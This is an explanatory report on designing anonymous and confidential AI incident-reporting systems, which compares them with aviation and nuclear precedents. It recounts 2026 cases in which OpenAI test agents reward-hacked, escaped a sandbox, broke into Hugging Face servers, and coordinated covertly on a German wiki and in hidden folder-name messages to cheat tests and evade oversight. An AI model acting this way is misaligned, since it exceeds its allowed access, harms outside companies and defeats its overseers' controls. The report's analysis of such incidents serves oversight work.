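# Anonymous Incident Reporting for AI and Its Use in Estimating Risk

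## What AI incident reporting is and why anonymity matters

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a body outside the immediate team when an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused harm, or escaped the controls its operators set. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such systems, many of which hide the reporter's name from everyone except the staff who receive the report. AI has little comparable. Two episodes in 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrate what an AI reporting system would have to catch and why the people best placed to report incidents might prefer to stay silent.

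### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a weakness in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. The models worked as agents, which are programs that act on their own over many steps. They ran inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory.

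According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began exploiting an unknown flaw in that server on 8 July and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended route to a high score.

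Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged odd activity on its own infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI's first public statement (2026), on 21 July, credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That was true but incomplete, because by the company's later timeline the alert came three days after Hugging Face had published its disclosure.

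Governments did not all receive the same notice of the incident. According to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, European Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public. In the United States, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI's answers to his questions did not name any agency or police force it had told. California has a reporting law for the most capable models, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that state officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold.

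### The German wiki

Six weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Reuters reported a different episode that OpenAI had not volunteered. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter (4 September), describes how OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site as a message board to trade tips on cheating in tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they did. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. A small group of researchers, including the head of an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for this kind of activity.

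Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Others said that people inside the company, including some legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false.

It is still unclear when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the researchers' server records, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this to mean that employees had found the message board and shut it down. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited their view that this happened by June. Such logs are decent evidence of who visited a page but rather poor evidence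 of what the visitors understood or whom they told. OpenAI's statement of 5 September gave no date. The company acknowledged the takeover and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, as quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in public (The Standard, 2026). It did file a report on the wiki with the European Commission, but a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Within days of the first story, Reuters reported that outside investigators had found at least ten more sites with similar messages.

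### Hazard, near miss and incident

OpenAI's defence depends on what counts as an incident. A hazard is a standing condition that makes an incident possible. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped the limits set for it. Legal definitions are narrower and vary from law to law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange similar terms as a lifecycle: a hazard meets an external environment, producing a "situation" that leads to a near miss or a harm event, both of which they count as incidents. The definition used here differs from theirs in counting an escape as an incident even if nobody gets hurt.

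Every stage occurred in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. The hazards already existed in early May, when many agents shared one credential for a package server with undiscovered flaws, and some had tasks that were impossible without internet access. The rest comes from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stage | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails | Near miss | Nobody on record |
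| 13 May | Agents start finding and answering notes that other agents have left on the server | Hazard | Nobody on record |
| 26 May | Agents get through to the internet, partly with the help of those notes | Incident | An internal team, at about that time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents probing the internal network from the server | Incident | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
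| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents have administrator control of it | Incident | Incident responders; the server's maker learnt of the flaw on 6 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Incident with harm to an outside company | Hugging Face, within days |

The entry for 13 May is the hardest to classify. The agents broke no control to write their notes, since OpenAI had given them the credential, and the notes harmed nobody. But the message board made later escapes easier. After OpenAI blocked the old route, agents that had trained while the board existed rebuilt one in July by hiding messages in folder names. A system that accepted only reports of damage would have excluded both this entry and the wiki. Cases like these are the main argument for collecting reports of hazards and near misses as well as harms.

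These definitions also leave aside a dispute over what to call such events. After the July disclosure, some commentators spoke of a "warning shot" and others objected to such language. Common Dreams quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who argued that "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system that was doing an assigned task. She may be right about the cause, but an engineer can report that an agent left its sandbox without first determining why, and it is better if the reporting form leaves out that question.

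### What outsiders see, and what insiders risk

Apart from one software flaw, everything in that table that people had noticed was known only inside OpenAI until Hugging Face caught the intruders. Even there, the information did not spread far. One team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the responders of 27 June had traced the alert to an improvised message board. Yet OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. A reporting channel that reached beyond the immediate team might have brought these observations to one person, though that person might not have stopped the tests.

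OpenAI invited two outside groups, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Casar, they got six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and so must weigh how hard to press. GovAI observes that across 2026 the public learnt of incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and whatever developers chose to disclose. The number of incidents that remain unreported is guesswork. Blumenthal's letter repeats a remark that *Time* magazine attributed to an OpenAI staff member, that "internally, related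 incidents have been happening for a while".

The people who know most work at the company and have the most to lose by speaking. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* described two employees who had emailed executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The company's spokesman said that it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. Even so, the two employees had given a warning under their own names, seen no new security measures follow, and could not assume that taking it elsewhere would be lawful or safe. The newspaper noted that its sources were not authorised to speak publicly.

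Companies face a similar problem. A developer that reports its own incident gives regulators, litigants and competitors information they can use against it. In the Hugging Face case, Blumenthal observed that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime. A firm that stays silent may avoid these consequences.

Incident reporting systems try to change this calculation by protecting reporters from some of the consequences of giving information. The system might keep the reporter's identity secret or offer a safe harbour, a rule that shields people who report in good faith from certain penalties or legal uses of the report. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for AI developers. The European Commission offers a weaker protection, which removes only one reason for staying silent. Its template for serious incidents makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,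 according to the law firm act legal's note *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Protecting reporters means giving up some chances to use their information against a person or company that may deserve it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that systems rarely succeed both in learning from incidents and in punishing those responsible, because a voluntary channel is of little use if reporters expect to be fined. People who think AI companies already get off lightly have some reason to dislike this protection, but without it the authorities would mostly have no report to use. The wiki episode supports this to some extent, since the public's information came from outside researchers and from insiders who would not be named.

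### Open, confidential and anonymous

Reporting systems differ in who can learn the reporter's identity. An open report includes the reporter's name, as the two employees' emails did. In a confidential report, only the receiving body knows who the reporter is. In an anonymous report, even the receiving body cannot identify the reporter. Journalists' unnamed sources are usually confidential in this sense, because the journalist knows who they are.

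Under confidential reporting, the receiving body knows who the reporter is, so it can call them to ask which server was involved and check that two accounts of one event did not come from the same person. The reporter must trust the body to keep their identity secret, even under subpoena. Anonymous reporting requires much less trust, but the body loses much of its ability to ask questions unless the system lets the body and the reporter exchange messages without names.

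Removing a reporter's name does not always hide who they are. Few companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and perhaps a dozen people on a given night know that a particular test misbehaved. Any OpenAI manager who read a report in May 2026 that agents were leaving notes for each other on a package server would have known which company it concerned and roughly which team. Before anyone outside sees a report, the receiving body therefore de-identifies it by removing whatever would show who sent it or which company it is about. The more detail it removes, the less an engineer elsewhere can learn from the report.

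### Whistleblowing and public databases

People often confuse incident reporting with whistleblowing, and the wiki case shows why the two should be kept separate. "Our agents have written thousands of messages on somebody else's website" is an incident report because it describes an event without having to identify a culprit. "Executives told us to keep quiet about it", which unnamed employees alleged according to Nolan, is whistleblowing because it accuses people of wrongdoing and is addressed to someone with the power to act. An accusation needs evidence about people, a right of reply for the accused and usually an outcome. An engineer who wants to log a badly configured test environment should not have to accuse a colleague. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their framework, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) puts AI safety concerns under a separate heading from misconduct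 such as retaliation.

The boundary is not always clear in practice. The emails that the New York Times saw were essentially hazard reports, but once executives had set them aside and employees went to the press, the story was about the executives.

Public incident databases mostly collect incidents that have already become public. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers and publishes a filtered list. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and classifies them automatically. Wei and Heim regard such databases as a good first step, but find that they lack backing from industry and often lack the detail needed to learn anything about safety. The OECD monitor has at least two entries for the wiki takeover, which began in May 2026 and stayed out of the news until September. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki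 to Evade Detection* (2026) places the start in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. Software wrote both summaries, and anyone who used them to count incidents per year would record two events in two wrong years.

### The two questions

A central body is an organisation that collects reports from many companies or people and analyses them together to find out what is going wrong and how likely something much worse is.

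A single good report can do much to achieve the first. If a package server can become a way out of a sandbox at OpenAI, other developers with a similar setup would want to know early. The New York Times noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped testing environments and attacked outside systems.

The second question needs numbers that individual accounts lack. The Standard reported that when OpenAI published six case reports in September, it warned that they were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. To estimate a rate, the central body must know the number of incidents and the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of agent runs. It must also allow for the reporting probability, the share of detected incidents that anyone reports. Then it must judge what smaller incidents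 imply about larger ones. The sequence from 8 May to 13 July makes it plausible that small escapes come before large ones, but a single sequence that ended badly doesn't show how many similar ones stopped early and went unrecorded. Casar had asked OpenAI for figures close to those needed, namely how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. When he wrote again in September, he had received neither.

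## Choosing the purpose of the system and the body that runs it

The designer of a reporting system has to decide early whom it is for, because the choice affects who will report, how much they will admit and which organisation they will trust. Casar wanted his figures so that Congress could hold OpenAI to account, while an engineer at a rival developer might want the same figures to judge how likely her own sandbox is to leak.

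### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim call a system learning-oriented if it aims to prevent future harm by helping companies and governments adapt after past incidents. An accountability system imposes corrections or penalties on those responsible, and may deter others. In practice the two goals lead to opposite design choices. An accountability system needs a precise definition of the offence so that punishment is fair, and a legal duty to report, because few companies will voluntarily report something they could be fined for. A learning system needs people to explain their own mistakes, including small and embarrassing details that a statute is unlikely to list.

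On 27 June, OpenAI staff advised that testing need not stop. Someone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know what they saw and why continuing seemed reasonable. If a prosecutor could obtain the same account, the staff's lawyers would probably tell them to write as little as possible. Wei and Heim note that some firms keep less detailed records from the start because they fear a court will read them.

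Reporting systems meant to hold companies accountable have also had success. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 finding by Kesari that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in American states that required firms to report security breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because firms took more care. A system meant for learning cannot put the same pressure on a company that is unwilling to learn.

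Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven choices, one of which is its goal. The right-hand column below shows how these choices apply to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the American system that AI proposals most often use as a model.

| Dimension | Options | Choice made for ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, outsiders or governments may report; a company, private database or agency may receive | Aviation workers report to NASA, a research agency |
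| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Disclosure, after de-identification |

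The nine industries Wei and Heim studied are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified 28 individual systems, all in the first seven industries, because reporting in workplace safety and healthcare is scattered among employers and hospitals. Fifteen of the systems aim at learning and 13 at accountability. Regulators run 11 of the 13, and the other two are channels for reporting reactions to vaccines. Wei and Heim chose systems they found interesting, so the proportions mean little, but the link between accountability and regulators is clear.

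Regulators also run four of the 15 learning systems, all of them voluntary. Three belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. In one, the Aviation Safety Action Program, the pilots' union, the airline and the FAA sign an agreement, and the FAA limits the discipline that a reporter can face. A regulator can therefore run a learning system if reporters trust that it will limit its power to punish them. The FAA's first attempt at such a system, in 1975, did not win pilots' trust.

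### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground.

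United's pilots had reported their near miss to a new internal programme, and the airline warned its other crews. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the FAA also heard about it, but there was no recognised way to warn the rest of the industry. Linda Connell, who later directed ASRS, recalled in *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The warning stayed within one company, much as knowledge of the agents' message board stayed within one team at OpenAI.

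In May 1975 the FAA launched its own reporting programme and offered to waive some penalties for people who reported promptly, but pilots distrusted it. Reynard, who ran ASRS from 1980 to 1996, attributes this in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* to misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting sensitive accounts. Connell said in General Aviation News (2012) that nobody sent in a single report because the FAA could take away a pilot's licence.

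Connell's version has become the standard story, but her statement to AOPA that the programme had received nothing after six months is hard to reconcile with the dates. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, date the first proposal for a NASA system to June 1975 and the signed agreement between the two agencies to 15 August, three months after the launch. The FAA seems to have changed course because pilots objected, before the programme had run for six months. Connell also remembered the pilots' union telling the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself and suggesting NASA instead.

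NASA suited the role because it did research on human error and had no power to discipline anyone. Under the agreement the FAA pays for the system and grants reporters limited immunity, while NASA collects the reports, removes identifying details and analyses them. An advisory committee from across the industry helped design the system. NASA's *ASRS* credits much of the system's acceptance to the committee's members, who argued for it in their unions and associations.

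ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. About 99% of the reporters gave enough detail for staff to contact them, according to Billings and colleagues. Reporters seem to have been willing to identify themselves to someone other than the regulator. Along with the change of host, the FAA had promised not to seek reporters' identities, and Connell credits its deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on strong immunity. The history supports combining a neutral host with legal protection, but we can't tell from it what NASA would have achieved without the promises.

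The rail industry's experience suggests that a trusted host is not enough to secure participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run the new scheme. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and that some of those withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. Anyone in aviation can report to ASRS without their employer's agreement, whereas the rail scheme needed companies to sign up. An AI incident reporting system that accepted reports only from employees of participating developers would have the same weakness.

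### Nuclear power's industry-run institute

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel appointed by President Carter. INPO evaluates the utilities that fund it. It has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

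INPO works mainly by evaluating plants with teams that include people from other companies. Slides from a talk at Stanford's CISAC by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, describe how these evaluations put pressure on companies through blunt language, numerical grades and debriefings for chief executives. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it can escalate to a company's board if the company does not respond, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, report that some members challenged INPO in its first five years and that a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

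These accounts come mostly from insiders, but Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard academic study, also treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the mechanism, which is that after Three Mile Island each utility could expect to suffer politically for an accident at another utility's plant. In the words of INPO's *Member Services*, "the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

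Peer pressure within the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has always had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's 22 members include every organisation licensed by the NRC to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The NRC endorses some of INPO's programmes, and the two bodies together prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered copying INPO for offshore oil. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

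INPO has never been tested alongside a weak regulator, though 2026 has come closer to such a test. A February discussion summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* concluded that events of the past year had challenged the NRC's independence. Two months later, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several reactor startups were reluctant to join INPO. One newcomer, TerraPower, joined in July, the first advanced reactor company to do so (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). It is too early to say whether the others will follow. Their reluctance is still a warning for AI, because a body founded by companies that had been through the same scare has less influence over companies that arrive later.

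### Who could host an AI system

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly receive AI incident reports. The entries below are judgements based on how similar organisations have behaved in other industries and on existing proposals for AI.

| Host | Access | Independence | Expertise | Powers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand reports and records | From companies, usually; has its own reputation to protect | Uneven, competes with AI firms for staff | Fines, orders, investigations | Fear of prosecution, so companies report the legal minimum |
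| Non-regulatory agency | Whatever people volunteer | From companies and enforcers; relies on government money | Good on research and standards | Warnings and publication | Too few reports, or a stagnant budget |
| Industry association | Close, through members' staff | Weak, since members pay | The best | Peer pressure | Capture by members; outsiders stay out |
| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever each developer allows | From government; less so from developers | Strong on testing, few staff | Publicity | Mildness, to keep access |
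| International body | Through national governments | From any one company, not from states | Thin on frontier engineering | Common formats and sharing | Slowness; states withhold reports |

A regulator's main advantage is that it can compel organizations to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) goes furthest in applying compulsion to AI. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and order every relevant developer to improve its security. However, the scheme covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face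 break-in, which began in an internal test.

Compulsory reporting makes people less candid. Another drawback, Wei and Heim point out, is that regulators sometimes prefer not to invite reports that would make their own supervision look poor.

Moving the system away from the regulator reduces the fear of prosecution but does not end it. Reynard explains that ASRS staff must send any report of a criminal act to the Justice Department with the reporter's name still on it. This rule causes little trouble in aviation because such reports are rare. In the first three months, NASA's lawyers had to consider one report, and they decided it described no crime. An AI host would face the problem much sooner, since it is unclear who, if anyone, commits a crime when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. Legislators would have to settle that question before a NASA-style promise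 of secrecy meant much to an AI engineer.

Several early proposals favoured a non-regulatory agency. In *Message Incoming*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress for a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies, researchers and the public could all report to it, and those who shared redacted versions of their reports would get better access to the hub's data. They chose NIST because it works with industry on standards and, like NASA in aviation, has no enforcement role. They estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year, based loosely on the budgets of two other federal programmes.

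Croxton and colleagues' proposal is weak on what happens to a report after it is submitted. It would let staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with unspecified steps to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward. Pilots rejected a similar arrangement in 1975. Funding could also become a problem over time. ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017, but Connell told AOPA that its funding had been flat since 1997.

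Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) disagree with the NASA model on a more basic point. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, they want any government body that receives reports to have information security, technical competence, independence and "governance capacity", meaning the resources and legal authority to act on what it learns. NASA lacks that authority, which is partly why pilots trusted it.

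The disagreement looks smaller when one considers who reports in each scheme. Kolt and colleagues are writing about companies that send governments details of their training runs, risk assessments and safety incidents. A government gains little from this material if it cannot act on it. An employee with a worrying story has more reason to prefer a recipient with no power to act. Kolt and colleagues also call for information security, which any host would need, since a collection of accounts of how AI agents escaped would be well worth stealing.

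Industry associations have the best engineers but also the most obvious conflict of interest. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Oxford, supports the case for them with examples from aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia improved safety. It names the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, as a potential counterpart in AI.

In 2026 a working group under the Linux Foundation proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in which participating organisations would pool reports of AI security incidents. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the design has no equivalent of NASA, because governments and standards bodies would be only "non-controlling observers". INPO's members also pay for and staff the body that grades them, but a regulator can close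 their plants and an insurer can charge them more for a bad grade. Without similar outside pressure, members would probably capture the exchange. They could do so without suppressing reports outright, by gradually agreeing over many meetings that reputational damage counts as a safety reason for not publishing.

Non-profit evaluators have better access to the evidence than most government staff, but they work on terms set by the developer, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Private hosts can gain wide support. Wei and Heim give the example of a dam safety programme at Stanford University, whose database draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies, whereas most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

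The closest precedent for an international body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate incident systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Wei and Heim note that the agency generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before joining the one for power plants. An international AI reporting system would probably have to wait for national ones in the same way. Accascina suggests that, in the meantime, bodies such as the OECD could help define categories and distribute de-identified lessons without seeing confidential reports.

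No single host does well on every criterion, which is a reason to use more than one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reporting by companies, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and reporting by the public, with a separate independent agency to investigate significant incidents. This resembles the system in American aviation, where the FAA enforces rules, NASA collects incident reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power.

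Combining compulsory and voluntary reporting would also give better estimates of risk than either alone. NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, and Reynard says compulsory ones tend to be superficial. With both, regulators can count incidents from the reports companies are required to file and learn why they happened from individuals. Adding channels risks duplication, though. In American cybersecurity, according to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Two well-separated channels for AI would probably capture most of the benefit, with a regulator running the compulsory one and an agency without enforcement powers running the voluntary one.

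### Where the aviation comparison breaks

Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS is the right model for AI, and the strongest reasons for doubt have more to do with the industry than with the host. The first reports to ASRS came from airline crews, business and private flyers, military pilots and air traffic controllers, so a report with its names removed could have come from any of thousands of people. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies. If two of them stayed away, the central body would lose much of its information, and if two dominated its advisory committee, the other members would be too few to oppose them effectively.

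Pilots also had a union strong enough to refuse the regulator. Wei and Heim describe unions in the AI industry as virtually non-existent, which leaves nobody to bargain for the people who would report incidents.

Competition also matters more in AI than in aviation. United lost nothing by telling other airlines about a confusing approach to Dulles, but an AI company that describes an escape in useful detail may reveal how it trains its models or what its next one can do. Nuclear operators had little to fear from one another when they founded INPO, because most utilities then sold power within their own territories. Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing information only with developers that contribute it. They also suggest that each developer could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith. The first idea works best when every member expects to learn something,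 and a company that believes it is well ahead of its rivals may decide that it has little to gain from their reports.

A more basic difference is that people in aviation agree on what a normal flight looks like. The United crew could recognise their mistake after landing because they had flown below a set minimum altitude. Nobody at OpenAI had a comparable standard for judging whether agents should leave notes for each other on a package server. Wei and Heim add that the field has not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. Ortega offers a partial substitute, in which a developer would write a structured argument, before releasing a model, that the model poses no serious threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. This would at least set expectations in advance, but the company being judged would write them, and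 a vague argument would be hard to contradict.

AI incidents are also harder for outsiders to detect than aviation incidents. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, observed that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from its pilot, while a body overseeing AI has no comparable view. Voluntary reports in aviation help explain events that other people can often detect. In AI, the report may be the only evidence that anything happened, so the case for compulsory reporting is stronger than it was for pilots.

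Finally, many copies of the same AI agent can meet the same weakness on the same afternoon, whereas a misleading chart endangers one crew at a time. The takeover of the German wiki shows how quickly one habit can spread. A host that only counted reports could record one fault as thousands, or thousands of events as one. It would also have to work faster than ASRS, which sent out 130 alert bulletins in its first three months and had replies to 108 of them a month later. At OpenAI, only two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI host would need staff on call and a named engineer at each developer who could act on a warning the same day.

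## Deciding which events are reportable

Staff on call can respond only to events that somebody thought worth reporting. The trigger is the rule that defines which events people should report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists four parts of a reporting duty: a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a consequence. It finds that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. Where a duty exists, a few words can determine whether it covers an event. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI reported to the European Commission, fell short of California's threshold.

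### Four official definitions

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found the field still split between definitions that require actual harm and those that include potential harm.

Four official texts matter most to someone designing a reporting system. The OECD published its definition of an AI incident in 2024 and reuses it in its common reporting framework. The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, uses "critical safety incident". New York adopted California's wording in place of an earlier version that required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage.

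The newest text in the table is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October 2026. It defines an "SI control incident", a term that uses "SI" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The table's wording for the other three texts comes from Sidhu and colleagues.

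| Clause | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | California and New York: critical safety incident | US agencies: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system | "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system | One of four listed events involving a frontier model | "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls |
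| Harm to people | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or bodily injury | Not needed |
| Harm to infrastructure, property or the environment | Any disruption or harm, including harm to communities | Serious harm; for infrastructure, "serious and irreversible" disruption | Only if a catastrophic risk materialises | Not needed |
| Breach of rights | Human, fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not included | Not needed |
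| Reportable without harm | Nothing | Nothing | Deception of the developer, under strict conditions | Anything that fits; near misses have a separate definition |
| Training and internal use | Included, through "development" | Not mentioned | Included in part | Included |

Under the OECD and EU definitions, an event qualifies only if it leads to one of the listed harms. An agent could operate freely on the internet for a month without meeting either definition if none of these harms followed. The EU definition requires most of the harms to be serious, but it sets no such condition for infringements of fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify without injuring anyone. A break-in that exposed personal data might also qualify, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

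California's list has some surprising gaps. Theft of a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and loss of control of a model are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, but the term covers only disasters with mass casualties or enormous losses.

The only event on the list that doesn't require harm to have occurred is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In practice, a company would have to conclude that its own model had become materially more likely to cause a disaster, and then tell the state. The law's duty to assess risks is broader. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*,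 developers must already assess whether a model could evade oversight during internal use.

A control incident depends instead on whether the agent broke through limits set by its operator. The agencies include actions "during agent development, evaluation, or use", even if they affect no one outside the company. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters because operators often don't think to forbid something until an agent has done it. OpenAI, for example, had no written rule against agents leaving each other notes on a package server.

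Neither the EU nor the state rules reliably cover events that happen inside a developer's company. GovAI recommends extending both to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. For American companies generally, CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* concluded in September 2026 that developers may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour they find in testing.

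### Why prompt injection falls outside the control incident

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The American agencies treat an agent that obeys such instructions as "instructed", even though its operator did not want this. They also treat a backdoored model, which somebody has secretly built to misbehave, as instructed. Neither prompt injection nor a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

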